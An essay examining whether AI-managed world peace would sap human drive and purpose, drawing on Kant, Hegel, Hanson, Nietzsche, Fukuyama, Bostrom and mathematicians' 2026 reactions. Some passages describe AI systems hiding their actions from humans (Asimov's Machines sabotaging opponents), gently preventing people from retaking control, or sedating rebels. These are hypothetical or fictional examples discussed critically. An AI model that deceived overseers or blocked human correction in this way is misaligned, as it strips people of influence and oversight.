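# Loss of human drive and purpose under AI-managed peace

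## What AI-managed peace would be, and what might be lost

AI-managed peace is a hypothetical condition in which well-intentioned artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably prevent war, violence and serious hardship across the world. Even if the technology worked well, it is unclear whether people who no longer had to defend themselves, feed themselves or solve their own problems would still do anything difficult, or have a reason to. Some fear that human progress would stop, and others that people would lose the sense that their efforts matter, even if they kept busy. Opponents reply that people strive for many reasons unrelated to danger or hardship, or that well-intentioned AI systems would take care not to cause such a loss.

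"Good intent" here means that the systems pursue people's welfare, whether or not they have minds. This danger differs from the more familiar one of misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and would reject. In AI-managed peace, any harm comes from the systems doing their job.

### Four levels of management

A great deal depends on how much the systems manage. There are four levels, and each includes those before it.

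Level 1 is the absence of war. Suppose two states quarrel over a dam on a shared river. AI systems forecast the river's flow, verify where each army is, and propose terms that both governments accept before either mobilises. At this level, the systems do not intervene in violence between individuals, such as a man attacking his neighbour.

At level 2 there is no violence of any kind. A system detects the man's threats and alerts his brother, who arrives in time to talk him down. The man is still angry that night, and he still has to work to pay his rent.

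At level 3, nobody on Earth has unmet material needs. When the man loses his job, he still gets food, housing and medical care. Nobody has to work to eat, but some work may still be necessary. For example, the clinic that treats him may depend on a human nurse.

At level 4 there is no practical need for human effort. The nurse no longer needs to work either, because machines do her job better than she did. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls deep redundancy, in which effort has no practical use, even to the person making it. One treatment keeps the man fit without exercise, and another teaches him Greek without study.

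The levels need not arrive in that order. Big Think's *Philosopher Nick Bostrom’s predictions on life in an AI utopia*, an article on Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024), opens with an experiment by psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who placed two groups of eleven-year-old boys in an Oklahoma park. Apart from some insults, they lived in peace until he made them compete for food, and then they fought. Sherif concluded that scarcity was one of the main drivers of human conflict. A fight between boys at a camp is weak evidence about the causes of war. But if he was right, AI systems might have to provide the abundance of level 3 before they could guarantee level 1, and a world without war but otherwise much like ours might never exist.

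### Four losses

People who worry about such a world fear different losses. Some fear losing drive, the tendency to take on long, effortful projects and persist with them. Others fear losing purpose, the reasons for effort that a person believes are real, usually because something depends on the effort. Skill and influence are also at risk, and a person can lose any one of the four without losing the others.

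A composer who has lost drive may still have a commission, an orchestra waiting, and a firm belief that her town needs the piece. She may be as able as ever, with nobody interfering, yet month after month she gets no further than the first page.

A mathematician works ten hours a day on a theorem that a machine proved last year. She is as able and persistent as ever, and her vote counts as much as anyone's, but she lacks purpose because she cannot name anything that would go differently if she stopped.

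A fishing crew have steered by satellite for twenty years and can no longer fix their position by the stars. They still work hard, their families live on the catch, and the skipper decides where to fish. They have lost a skill, and this loss of human skill and know-how through reliance on machines is usually called enfeeblement.

Finally, people can be disempowered, meaning they lose influence over what happens, and still keep their drive, purpose and skill. A nurse might be expert and devoted, with patients who would suffer without her, while AI systems set her hospital's budget and her country's laws and no vote or protest changes their decisions.

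One loss may well lead to another. People who see no point in a task may stop trying, people who stop trying fall out of practice, and people without skill are badly placed to supervise the machines that run their affairs. But each of these steps is a causal claim that could be false. A finding that pilots fly worse by hand after years of autopilot would be evidence about their skill, but it would not show whether they had grown idle or had come to think flying pointless.

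### The argument

In its general form the argument has four premises.

1. Human drive or purpose depends on opposition, need or stakes.
2. AI management removes the opposition, need or stakes in question.
3. No adequate substitute arises.
4. The condition lasts.

Therefore human progress ends, or human life loses much of its value.

This argument contains so many alternatives that it is a family of arguments with different strengths. Arguments about drive lead most naturally to the conclusion about progress, meaning growth in knowledge, art, institutions and technical power. They make a causal claim that history, economics and psychology can test at least roughly. Arguments about purpose lead to the conclusion about value, and evidence alone cannot settle them because they rest partly on a view of what makes a life go well.

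Even the conclusion about progress depends on an unstated value judgement. At level 4, AI systems might design vaccines and prove theorems faster than people ever did, so that knowledge grew without any human contribution. Anyone who still calls that a loss must believe that it matters who makes the progress.

The argument probably fails most often because its first two premises don't match. Someone may argue persuasively that people need opposition and then point out that AI systems would end war, but a world without war still has elections, lawsuits, rival laboratories and chess. The argument works only if war in particular supplies the drive, or if the systems suppress every kind of rivalry, which is far more than level 1 requires.

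Different versions therefore need different levels:

- Arguments from rivalry, of which Immanuel Kant gave the classic statement, start at level 1, where they can concern only war. At level 2 they can add the threat of personal violence.
- Arguments from comfort start at level 3. Below it, most people must still work for a living, so the loss of need cannot be what makes them idle.
- Arguments from redundancy start at level 4. As long as the nurse's patients need her, her effort has a point, however comfortable she is.

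One can consistently accept the argument at level 4 and reject it at level 1. The loss of influence does not depend on the level in the same way. A system able to stop every army has power over every government, so people could be disempowered even at level 1 while their working lives went on much as before.

The word "adequate" in premise 3 is hard to interpret because a substitute for danger and want can be adequate for one thing and useless for another. Possible substitutes include sport, art, scholarship and difficulties that people set themselves. Competitive chess, for example, may give a player all the purpose she wants without advancing medicine. A critic who points to flourishing chess clubs therefore answers the worry about purpose, at least for chess players, but not the worry about progress.

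Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but the argument is much weaker without it. If a listless generation or its children could take some tasks back from the machines, society would recover after a bad century. A permanent loss requires lock-in, a state of society that is very hard to reverse. Skill and influence therefore matter as well as drive and purpose. People could not easily take back control of a power grid if they had forgotten how to run it, or if the AI systems would gently prevent them from trying.

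### Two early fictions

Both the condition and the worry appeared in science fiction in the early 1950s. Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set in 2052, when four computers called the Machines direct the economies of the world's four regions. Famine and war are over. Stephen Byerley, the politician who co-ordinates the regions, has noticed small faults, such as twenty thousand tons of surplus steel and a canal two months behind schedule. He suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, a movement of powerful men who resent the Machines, are disobeying the Machines' instructions, and he plans to outlaw it. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him that nothing is wrong. She explains that the Machines allow for disobedience and are causing the faults themselves, to remove their opponents from important posts with the least possible harm.

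The main loss in Asimov's story is influence. Byerley protests that mankind no longer has a say in its own future, and Calvin answers that it never had one, since economic forces, climate and war had always decided matters. Drive survives in most places. Two of the regions are expanding fast, and the official in charge of the north remarks that capable people are still in demand because somebody has to think of the right questions. Only the European official describes anything like a loss of drive, comparing her region to Greece under Roman rule, which she calls "a sort of death, but it was restful". Purpose survives too, partly because people overestimate how much depends on them. Calvin guesses that the Machines conceal what they do because the truth would hurt human pride.

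In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953), aliens keep the peace instead of machines. The Overlords station their ships above the great cities, supervise international affairs and otherwise let people run their own lives. A golden age follows, and culture fades. *Childhood's End* (2016), an essay that borrows Clarke's title, quotes the paragraph in which he explains why. Clarke gives three arguments there, about redundancy, rivalry and comfort, without distinguishing them. There were now "plenty of technologists, but few original workers", since it seemed futile to search for secrets that the Overlords had probably uncovered long before. The end of strife had nearly ended creative art. And people were too intent on enjoying their new freedom to look beyond it.

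In a critical study of the novel *Childhood's End*, Samuelson (1973) attributes the anxiety and lethargy of the golden age to the combination of the end of real suffering and people's feeling of inferiority to the aliens. On that reading, peace alone would not have sapped people's drive, and a peace that humans had made themselves might have turned out differently. Samuelson also points to New Athens, an island colony of artists who do not think their creations have any real value. Much like the mathematician with her finished theorem, they still work but have no purpose.

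Unlike an AI managing peace, the Overlords in Clarke's story are preparing human children for absorption into a cosmic mind, which ends humanity as a species of separate individuals. Cox-Strong argues in *Utopian Wasteland* that the novel's utopia is a façade that hides this plan, so a reader's unease may come as much from the deception as from the comfort.

Neither story is evidence of how people would behave, since Asimov and Clarke decided what their characters would do. Another reason for caution is Bostrom's remark to Big Think that "what makes for a good story is war, murder, and tragedies." He doubts that the best future to look at from outside would also be the best to live in.

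### AI and peacemaking in 2026

No AI system yet manages peace, even at level 1; at most, AI helps the people trying to make it. According to WTOP News' *How AI is helping groups in conflict zones* (2026), the company Transcend claims that its software cuts the analysis of a conflict from months to moments, but leaves trust and political will to human experts. The Red Cross uses AI to work out where people need help and to digitise a century of records on those missing in war. Using AI to prevent violence has remained more of a hope. *Secretary-General Tells Security Council That 'AI' Must Never Equal 'Advancing Inequality'* records a speech of December 2024 in which Guterres said that AI was already helping to clear landmines and predict displacement, and could "soon" spot patterns of unrest before violence broke out. The Council returned to the subject on 24 November 2026, in a debate that,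 according to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026), was to cover everything from early warning to recovery after war. Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* reports that Guterres told the Council AI could let mediators consult thousands of people and supply evidence for their work, but could not replace the relationships and trust on which settlements depend. He also warned of its growing use in selecting military targets. Two months earlier, in his last address to the General Assembly, he had urged leaders to end their wars. Slodkowski's *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech* (2026) notes that the major powers were increasingly bypassing the UN at the time. Fighting continued that summer in Ukraine, the Sahel and Sudan, and a United Nations statement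 conceded that diplomacy might have failed to prevent it.

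## The view that conflict and rivalry drive progress

An older line of thought treats war, and human quarrelsomeness in general, as one of the causes of progress, though most people think war interrupts it. Kant set out this view in a short essay of 1784, although he wanted peace himself. If the view is right, AI systems that kept the peace would also remove something that had made people inventive.

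### Kant on discord

In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant argues that human talents developed because of people's "unsocial sociability". People want company because they feel fully human only among others, but each also wants everything to go his own way and expects the others to resist. They can neither tolerate one another nor leave. Although people incline to laziness, each strives for rank among the rest out of vanity, greed and love of power, and in doing so he develops abilities he would otherwise never have used.

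Kant contrasts this with the life of shepherds in Arcadia, the idyllic countryside of classical poetry. He thinks their talents would stay hidden forever because they live in concord and mutual affection. But his shepherds lack hard work as well as rivals. Kant himself adds that people would like to live comfortably, and that nature throws them into "labor and trouble" so that they will look for a way out. If the shepherds are idle because their life is easy, the example supports the argument from comfort, which applies only from level 3 and so would not apply to a world that had only ended war.

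Johann Gottfried Herder, a former pupil of Kant's, had already rejected comparisons of this kind. *Kant's Theory of Progress* (McCloughan, 2003) explains that Herder thought every society has its own standards of virtue and happiness and is able to live up to them, so the shepherds might be doing perfectly well. Kant does not claim that they are unhappy. He says that nature seems to have aimed more at people's rational self-esteem than at their well-being. His argument that rivalry drives progress therefore leaves open whether progress makes anyone's life better. McCloughan also discusses the objection that history cannot have a goal, since nobody directs it. A reader can accept this objection and still hold that rivalry causes progress, because that claim does not depend on nature having intentions.

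Kant extends the claim to states. In the eighth of the essay's nine theses, he writes that no state can neglect its culture without losing power and influence among the others. A ruler who hampers his subjects' trade weakens his state abroad, so civil and religious freedom gradually spread. But Kant expects little from this pressure. He complains that rulers have no money left for schools because they have committed it all to future wars, and he hopes only that they will not obstruct their subjects' own slow efforts.

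Kant wants a league of states because he thinks war and preparation for war waste the powers that rivalry develops, and "stunt the full development of human nature". He wants the rivalry to continue under law. He writes that trees in a forest grow tall and straight because each competes with its neighbours for light, while a tree standing alone grows crooked. The trees compete by growing and cannot cut each other down. Laws put citizens in the same position, and a league would do the same for states. Hicks (2024), in *Hegel on war's purifying powers*, quotes a harsher remark in which Kant calls war "an indispensable means" of raising humanity to a higher stage, though Kant limits this claim to the stage of culture that humanity has reached so far.

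In the seventh thesis, he warns that if the league's united power kept states safe, "the vitality of mankind may fall asleep". His only reassurance is that some balance of action and counteraction would remain. He accepts the risk because he thinks that without such a balance people's powers might destroy each other.

By the time of *On Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant had lowered his demands. He still thinks that reason recommends a world republic, but since states will not accept one, he settles for a growing alliance without coercive power over its members. War would remain a constant danger. Even so, he prefers separate states to a universal monarchy. He argues that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so such a monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He hopes for a peace kept by a balance among vigorous competitors rather than one that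 comes from weakening everyone.

AI-managed peace would be far more reliable than Kant's alliance, and it might avoid his objection to world monarchy, since AI systems could perhaps govern distant provinces as well as near ones. In the sixth thesis of the 1784 essay, Kant argues that people need a master to make them obey the law, but that any master must be human and so needs a master too. He thought this problem had no complete solution, but he did not consider that the master could be a machine, which might solve it. He would probably still have objected, because he also held that humankind must achieve a just order by its own efforts. This objection would apply even if people stayed as energetic as ever under AI rule.

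### Hegel on stagnation

G. W. F. Hegel turned Kant's passing worry into an objection to lasting peace. In *Philosophy of Right* (1821), he argues that war preserves the ethical health of peoples, just as wind keeps the sea from turning foul. According to lecture notes printed with the book, he thought that during a long peace civil life expands, its departments "wall themselves in", and people's peculiarities harden until "in the long run men stagnate". He says a league of states would not help, because any such union must create an enemy for itself.

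Hegel's historical evidence, that successful wars have checked unrest at home and strengthened the state, concerns cohesion and does not show that anyone became more inventive. He also does not explain in this passage why competition inside a country could not keep its parts from hardening. Unlike Kant, he is mainly concerned with how war forces people to treat their property and their lives as less than final, and to risk both for the state. Smith (2014), in *Hegel's Views on War, the State, and International Relations*, reads these passages as an attempt to explain why anyone should willingly die for the state, which would make them more about purpose than drive. Scholars still disagree about how far Hegel approved of what he described. *Hegel, History, Hostility* contrasts early critics such as Karl Popper, who thought that he glorified war, with later readers who took him to be merely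 pessimistic about peace.

### Four mechanisms

Kant and Hegel leave it unclear how conflict is supposed to produce progress. Conflict could do so in at least four ways, and a peacekeeper would affect each differently.

Opposition may simply make people try harder. A violinist practises more because someone she knows has entered the same competition. This effect requires only a rival she takes seriously, so an end to war would not remove it.

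Competing states may reward ability. A prince who fears his neighbour hires engineers and map-makers, and if he underpays them they can leave for the neighbour's court. The threat of war gives the prince a reason to pay, but the engineers can bargain because they have somewhere else to go. The Cato Institute has published a case against world government, arguing that it would end "foot voting", in which people move to places with better government, and undermine competition between jurisdictions. A peace that kept many separate states would preserve both, although secure rulers might compete less.

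Conflict between states may remove failing institutions even if it makes nobody try harder. A kingdom that cannot collect taxes falls to one that can, and the better tax system spreads. This works only if failing states can disappear, and a peacekeeper that guaranteed every border would protect badly run states along with the rest.

Finally, upheaval may break up entrenched interests. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). Small groups with a shared interest, such as the firms in a cartel, organise more easily than the public because each member gets a large share of whatever the group wins. The longer a society is stable, the more of these groups it accumulates, and they slow growth by resisting new methods and competitors to protect their shares. Olson thought this explained why West Germany and Japan, where dictatorship and foreign occupation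 had destroyed such groups, grew so fast after 1945 while Britain lagged behind. On his account, the losing side in a war benefits from the destruction of these groups, and any other shock that dissolved them would have the same effect.

A peacekeeper might therefore cause the hardening that Hegel described. In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a government facing less outside competition is freer to suppress dissent and entrench itself. He compares governments with other complex systems. Large software systems become so tangled that their owners eventually discard them, and older firms grow more slowly than young ones, but industries with many firms seem to keep innovating. Hanson does not claim to know which of these a world government would resemble, and he asks whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

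### Cultural drift, selection and the stagnant world state

Hanson's larger theory is about how selection acts on cultures. Three centuries ago, he writes in *Our Big Oops*, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures that often faced war, famine and pandemics. When one adopted harmful customs, its neighbours soon replaced it. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and then, in effect, into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Because of peace, health and wealth, cultures now hardly ever die, while activists keep changing customs for reasons unrelated to survival. Hanson concludes that shared norms are undergoing "cultural drift", changing at random or moving back towards natural human inclinations such as laziness.

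He believes that innovation is running at record rates in technology and business, where individual firms can still vary their products and methods. He worries about norms that no individual can easily change, above all those about how many children to have. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, with innovation "grinding to a halt". Small, fertile and insular groups such as the Amish would inherit the world in a few centuries and, once rich and peaceful, begin to drift too.

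Peace is only one of several causes in this theory, along with the loss of variety and the speed of change. The theory also rests on an analogy with biology. According to the outline in *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, it starts from the premise that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and assumes the same is true of cultures. If people can notice that a custom is harming them and change it, the death of whole cultures matters much less. Hanson also uses "adaptive" to mean whatever helps a lineage survive, which need not be what most people would call progress. His examples of apparent drift, for instance, include more democracy and less war. He replies that a lineage has to survive to achieve anything else in the long term.

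Hanson comes closest to discussing AI-managed peace in *Beware Competent World Govt*. He imagines a world government run by futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to reach them. If its goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might prevent any rival from arising and leave cultural drift "to shrink us comfortably toward extinction". In *Dangers of Competent Governance* he suggests that weak government may be a large part of why competition survived for so long. Yet he also thinks futarchy is the most promising cure for drift, provided that people give it a long-term goal that a collapsing civilisation could not meet.

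Nick Land, a British philosopher, takes the case for selection much further. In a blog post called "Hell-Baked" (2015), he maintains that relentless culling produced everything admirable in living things, including intelligence, and that any relief from it reverses those gains. But Land does not promise that people will benefit, and he has long welcomed the prospect that competition will produce machines that surpass humanity. Someone who fears that AI-managed peace might end human progress would find little comfort in that. Assadi, by contrast, warns in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competitive pressure can take the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, as he thinks it did when agriculture arose. He lists a world government among the few things that could prevent this.

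The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, expresses a similar fear in religious terms. In an interview for the Hoover Institution (2024), he says that the slogan of the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy who comes to rule the world, is "peace and safety". He argues that people will give up almost anything for peace and safety if they believe the alternative is the end of the world, though he finds nothing wrong with either in itself. Thiel draws on a 1900 story by the Russian writer Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist promises "I shall bring peace" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Botz-Bornstein shows in *Peter Thiel, The Matrix, and Retrofuturism* that Thiel also draws on the jurist Carl Schmitt. The journalist Matthew d'Ancona quotes a later interview in which Thiel calls world government the "default political solution" that people offer for every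 existential risk.

Thiel makes two complaints about a world state. One is that nothing would check its power, since there would be nowhere outside it and nobody could move away. The other is that it would stagnate, which he attributes to control of technology rather than a lack of enemies. A government determined to prevent catastrophe would have to stop people from developing dangerous technologies, and for AI it might have to monitor "every keystroke everywhere". This control would end growth, and people would then become nastier because they could gain only at each other's expense. A peacekeeper would avoid much of this problem if it could prevent war while leaving most research free.

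### A contest between two rivals

How much effort a rivalry draws out, and how much of that effort is wasted, depends on how evenly matched the rivals are. Economists have a standard model of this, which they usually credit to Gordon Tullock. Two rivals compete for a prize worth P, and each one's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort. If they put in x and y, and a unit of effort costs the first rival c, her expected gain is

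P × x/(x + y) − c × x

She adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to her expected winnings, which happens when P × y/(x + y)² = c. Her rival does the same. If their costs are equal, their efforts are too, and the condition reduces to x = P/(4c).

Suppose two states compete for a province worth 100. Each spends 25, so together they spend half of what the province is worth. Each has an even chance of getting it, and tossing a coin would have given them the same chance without the spending.

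Suppose one state's unit cost rises to 4. In general, each side's effort equals P times the other side's unit cost, divided by the square of the sum of the two unit costs. The stronger state therefore puts in 100 × 4/25 = 16 and the weaker one 100 × 1/25 = 4. The weaker state cuts back because its unit cost has risen, and the stronger state can then reduce its effort too. Total effort falls from 50 to 20, although the value of the prize has not changed.

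An unbeatable peacekeeper is the extreme case. If an aggressor's unit cost were 99 and the peacekeeper's were 1, their efforts would be 0.01 and 0.99, and the two would spend about 2 between them. This illustrates the fear of lost vitality, since trying is no longer worthwhile even though nobody has forbidden it. But a contest between equals costs 50, so the peacekeeper also saves 48. Whether the world is better off depends on the by-products of the effort. Suppose that each unit of effort also brings outsiders a benefit worth b, as when wartime radar later guides airliners. The contest between equals then yields 50b, so it is worthwhile only if b is greater than 1. The cost has to include whatever the engineers would otherwise have invented, and this calculation does not count deaths.

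In the model, people choose how much effort to make by calculating what they will gain. It leaves out habit, pride and boredom, so it cannot show that people who stop arming will become listless in the rest of their lives.

### Contests without war

The same algebra applies to peaceful contests, which also have prizes. If two laboratories compete for a vaccine contract worth 100, at a unit cost of 1, each again puts in 25, and nobody is hurt. A peacekeeper that made war hopeless would not change this contest, and would free money and talent for it. Kant already made this point with his forest, and William James started from a similar thought in his search for a substitute for war.

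Defenders of the view can reply that no contract matters as much as survival. In the model, effort rises in proportion to the prize, so two states fighting for something worth 1,000 would each put in 250, but they would also waste ten times as much. A better reply is that somebody has to offer the peaceful prizes. The prince hired engineers because he was afraid, and a secure government might not bother. Prizes also wouldn't help much if AI systems entered the contests. A laboratory whose rival worked at a hundredth of its cost would be in the position of the aggressor facing the peacekeeper, and its staff would have just as little reason to try. However, that problem comes from the machines' ability, and it could also arise in a world full of wars.

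Prizes are least able to replace selection and upheaval. Firms go bankrupt and parties lose elections, but there is no equally gentle way to replace a failing state or culture. Hanson concedes in *Our Big Oops* that reviving war, poverty and disease would have "severe costs" and might not work, and looks in a later post for ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". A peacekeeper could, for example, let provinces secede or make every law lapse after thirty years unless a legislature renewed it. But it would be under little pressure to do so because, as Hanson points out elsewhere, a world government with no outside threats could preserve itself even if it was doing harm.

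## The view that effort without stakes loses its point

A peacekeeper might not need human rivalry to keep progress going, because AI systems could do the inventing. Some people would still object, because they worry less about how much gets discovered or built than about what would remain for people to do and whether any of it would be worth the effort.

Two different arguments lead to this worry. The first, about character, is that people who live in comfort and equality have nothing to prove, so they grow either complacent or restless. The second, about reasons, is that if a machine does everything better, a person's effort changes nothing, whatever her character. Because people can be lazy despite having good reasons to work, or ambitious without having any, evidence for one argument does little to support the other.

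### Nothing left to prove

Friedrich Nietzsche gave the best-known description of the comfortable character in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883). The prophet Zarathustra warns a crowd in a marketplace about "the last man", who no longer longs for anything beyond himself. Last men say they have invented happiness. They still work, because work entertains them, but they take care not to tire themselves. They quarrel but soon make up, to avoid upsetting their digestion. None of them is rich or poor, and none wants to rule or obey, because all of that takes too much effort.

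The crowd interrupts Zarathustra and begs him to turn them into last men. Nietzsche therefore grants that people would like such a life. He objects that contented people can no longer despise themselves, and so no longer want to become better than they are. This is hard to test, because a survey showing that everyone under AI-managed peace was content would not count against it. Anyone who thinks a life goes well if it is happy and harms nobody has little reason to agree with him.

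It is also unclear what turns people into last men. Kant's trees grow tall because they compete for light. Zarathustra instead fears that the soil will become too poor for tall trees, but he does not explain what exhausts it. Comfort may be the effect of people becoming last men rather than the cause, since people who dislike exertion will build a society that spares them from it. In that case, AI systems that ended hardship would not create last men, though they would make it easier for people to remain last men.

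In the summer of 1989, as communist rule was weakening in Eastern Europe, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama published the essay "The End of History?" He argued that liberal democracy might be the end point of humanity's ideological development, meaning that no rival system could still claim to be better. He expected events to continue, but wrote that the end of history "will be a very sad time", because economic calculation and technical problem-solving would replace the struggles that once called for courage and idealism. He also expected art and philosophy to end, leaving people to maintain a museum of the human past.

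In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), Fukuyama traced this sadness to the desire for recognition. He took from Plato the idea that one part of the soul, *thymos*, feels pride and indignation, and from Hegel the idea that the first men fought to the death for prestige alone. Most people want to be recognised as equals, and some want to be recognised as superior. Liberal democracy satisfies the first desire by giving everyone the same rights, but it has to divert the second into business, elections, science, sport and dangerous hobbies such as mountaineering.

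AI-managed peace would put more strain on this arrangement than liberal democracy does. At level 4, a founder could not build a company that beat the machines, and a scientist could not be first to a discovery, though a climber could still climb. Even the desire for equal recognition might go unmet. A citizen with equal rights knows that others consider him fit to help govern, but people under the guardianship of AI systems could reasonably doubt that anyone thought this of them. Losing influence would then hurt the pride even of people who had never wanted to outrank anyone.

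### Revolt against peace

Fukuyama predicts that the end of history will bring revolt as well as complacency. His 1989 essay ends by suggesting that the prospect of "centuries of boredom" might get history started again. In the book, he argues that people who cannot fight for a just cause, because an earlier generation won it, will fight against that cause. If their world is peaceful and prosperous, they will attack its peace and prosperity. He fears that humanity might become last men, or return to being first men, who fight bloody and pointless battles for prestige, this time with modern weapons.

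Fukuyama's examples are the Paris students of May 1968, whom he describes as the pampered children of a free and rich society, and the crowds that welcomed war in 1914. Both are open to other explanations. Two months before the Paris riots, the journalist Pierre Viansson-Ponté wrote in *Le Monde* that France was bored, which fits Fukuyama's account well. But the students also complained about their universities and the Vietnam War, and the millions of workers who went on strike that month wanted higher pay, among other things. The historian Jeffrey Verhey argued in *The Spirit of 1914* (2000) that enthusiasm for the war was far from universal in Germany, where many workers and farmers dreaded it. Boredom may have motivated some people in both years without being the main cause of either event.

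Even a few such people would complicate the case against AI-managed peace, because rebels have plenty of drive. If Fukuyama is right about them, peace does not make everyone listless, and it may not last. At level 1, the systems would stop armies but not riots. At level 2, they would stop rebels from hurting anyone, and the rebels might find a harmless rebellion as empty as the life they were rebelling against. Hopeless odds might not deter them, since people who fight out of boredom may not mind losing. A system designed to be kind might try to calm them through medication or a gentler upbringing, and if this worked, it would deliberately produce last men.

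### Redundant effort

The argument from reasons does not depend on anyone becoming lazy or bored. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) calls a world of deep redundancy "post-instrumental". In the less extreme case, which he calls shallow redundancy, machines have taken over paid work but people must still do some things for themselves. A retired accountant is already in roughly this position. Nobody needs her to add up figures, but she still has to walk if she wants strong legs and study if she wants to read Dante in Italian.

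Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, writes that Bostrom considers shallow redundancy a relatively superficial problem, which a better culture of leisure could solve. Many people who expect to lose their jobs would disagree. Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, cites a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by the AI company Anthropic, in which 64 per cent said they worried about losing jobs to AI. In another poll, Americans strongly preferred a policy of creating well-paid jobs to direct income support. Teslo infers that people fear losing agency and standing as well as income, and that a promise to cure cancer does not address those fears. The polls fit this reading, but some respondents may have preferred jobs simply because they expected a job to last longer than government payments.

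Deep redundancy removes these reasons too, because tiny robots could keep her fit while she slept and an AI system could edit her brain so that she knew Italian. She could still walk and study, but she could get all the same benefits without the effort.

Parenting, which Bostrom also considers, is a harder case. A machine might soothe a baby faster than her father can, never lose its temper, and later explain fractions better. If he wants only a calm and well-taught child, his effort is redundant. But a machine can't take his place in the audience at her school play, because she wants her father there. Deep redundancy therefore applies to the parts of parenting that matter for their results, but not to those that matter because of who does them. The two are difficult to separate, since a child's attachment to her father grows partly out of the chores he does for her.

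Human effort can still be useful when a machine could do better. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing one, because typing would take time away from her clients. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it would protect human work as long as there was more to do than machines could manage. Human effort becomes redundant only when machine labour is so plentiful that a person's help frees none of it for other uses. This assumes much more than that machines are better at the work, which is why the argument belongs to level 4.

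The philosopher John Danaher has explained most fully why redundancy would matter. In "Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?" (2017) and his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019), his concern is meaning rather than paid work, which he thinks is bad for many of the people who do it. He starts from theories on which a meaningful life requires both satisfaction and a contribution to something worthwhile outside oneself, such as helping others, finding out the truth or making something beautiful. If machines cured diseases and made discoveries, these good outcomes would no longer depend on people. Automation would thus sever the link between what people do and what happens in the world, and free time would not restore it. Someone who gave up her job to fight malaria as a volunteer would not make her life more meaningful in this way if a machine were about to eradicate the disease anyway.

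Severance is a matter of degree, so it could begin before level 4. But the argument applies only where machines replace people. A chemist who uses an AI system to test a thousand compounds in a day contributes more to the eventual drug than she could alone, as long as the system can't do the work without her.

### The mathematicians of 2026

Mathematicians have had more chance than most people to learn how redundancy feels. AI systems solved a series of long-standing problems in 2026, and on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public. According to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), they contained full or partial proofs for some 372 open problems, about 300 of them formally verified. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, notes that none of the manuscripts settled a Millennium Prize Problem, each worth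 a million dollars, and that some later needed correction or withdrawal.

Hugo Duminil-Copin, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2022, cried so hard that night that he woke his daughter. He wrote that every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public had been solved at once, and that he felt paralysed. Matt Zaremsky, who had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, compared his group to archaeologists slowly uncovering a dinosaur until a company blew up the site, handed them the bones and drove away. Tasmin Chu, who is starting her career, told a blog collecting such testimonies that she grieved for the years of quiet thought she had expected to spend on her problem, rather than over its answer.

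In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, a post written before the October release, Hampshire, an aspiring mathematician in great distress, argues that discovery gives mathematics its spiritual quality. Even learning an old theorem, Hampshire writes, means retracing the steps of the person who discovered it. This was a reply to colleagues who had been consoling one another with the thought that they could still learn, teach and write proofs for pleasure. The post imagines a librarian who reads an author's mind as she begins a story, completes it in a million ways and publishes the best version. Hampshire thinks the author would probably go on writing, and asks why anyone would put her through it. She would still have the drive to write after losing most of her reasons for doing so.

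Other mathematicians describe different losses. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, quotes his colleague Josephine Yu, who felt that research put her in conversation with people across hundreds of years and now expects machines to dominate it. Bigganchinta's Bengali article *বিশ্বজুড়ে গণিতবিদেরা কেন কাঁদছেন* ("Why are mathematicians around the world crying?") reports that Steven Strogatz, a mathematician known for his popular books, thinks mathematicians are losing their identity as people who give the world something new, though he finds the change thrilling as well as frightening. His complaint is the closest of these to Danaher's argument.

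Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, is less sure that the loss is specific to machines. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a blog post of July 2026, he recalls that an AI model twice solved a problem he loved and had thought hard about, each time at the first attempt. He writes that it was unpleasant to "have the rug pulled out", but that he was also pleased to see the problems solved, and had felt much the same when another person got there before him. If he is right, some of the grief in October was ordinary disappointment felt all at once. But a mathematician beaten by a machine, unlike one beaten by a colleague, may see no chance of being first next time.

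These testimonies are weak evidence of how mathematicians in general feel, let alone everyone else. People who were upset had the most reason to write, and they wrote within days of a shock. A reporter for Understanding AI interviewed more than twenty mathematicians at a congress in July for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and many were optimistic about their own work, although that was before the largest results. Concerns about money and credit also make the testimonies harder to interpret. Chu had to rewrite a grant proposal due the following week, Hampshire expects nobody to pay for proofs that a machine can produce, and many others were angry at how OpenAI had behaved. In AI-managed peace at level 3 or above, nobody would depend on grants. The strongest evidence therefore comes from established professors such as Duminil-Copin and Strogatz,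 who had little need to fear for their livelihoods but still grieved.

The mathematicians also have plenty of other things to do. Jacob Tsimerman announced in July, at the congress where he received a Fields Medal, that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He expected AI to surpass professional mathematicians very soon, and he had found other work that he thought urgent. At level 4, people would have no such work to move to.

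### What purpose requires

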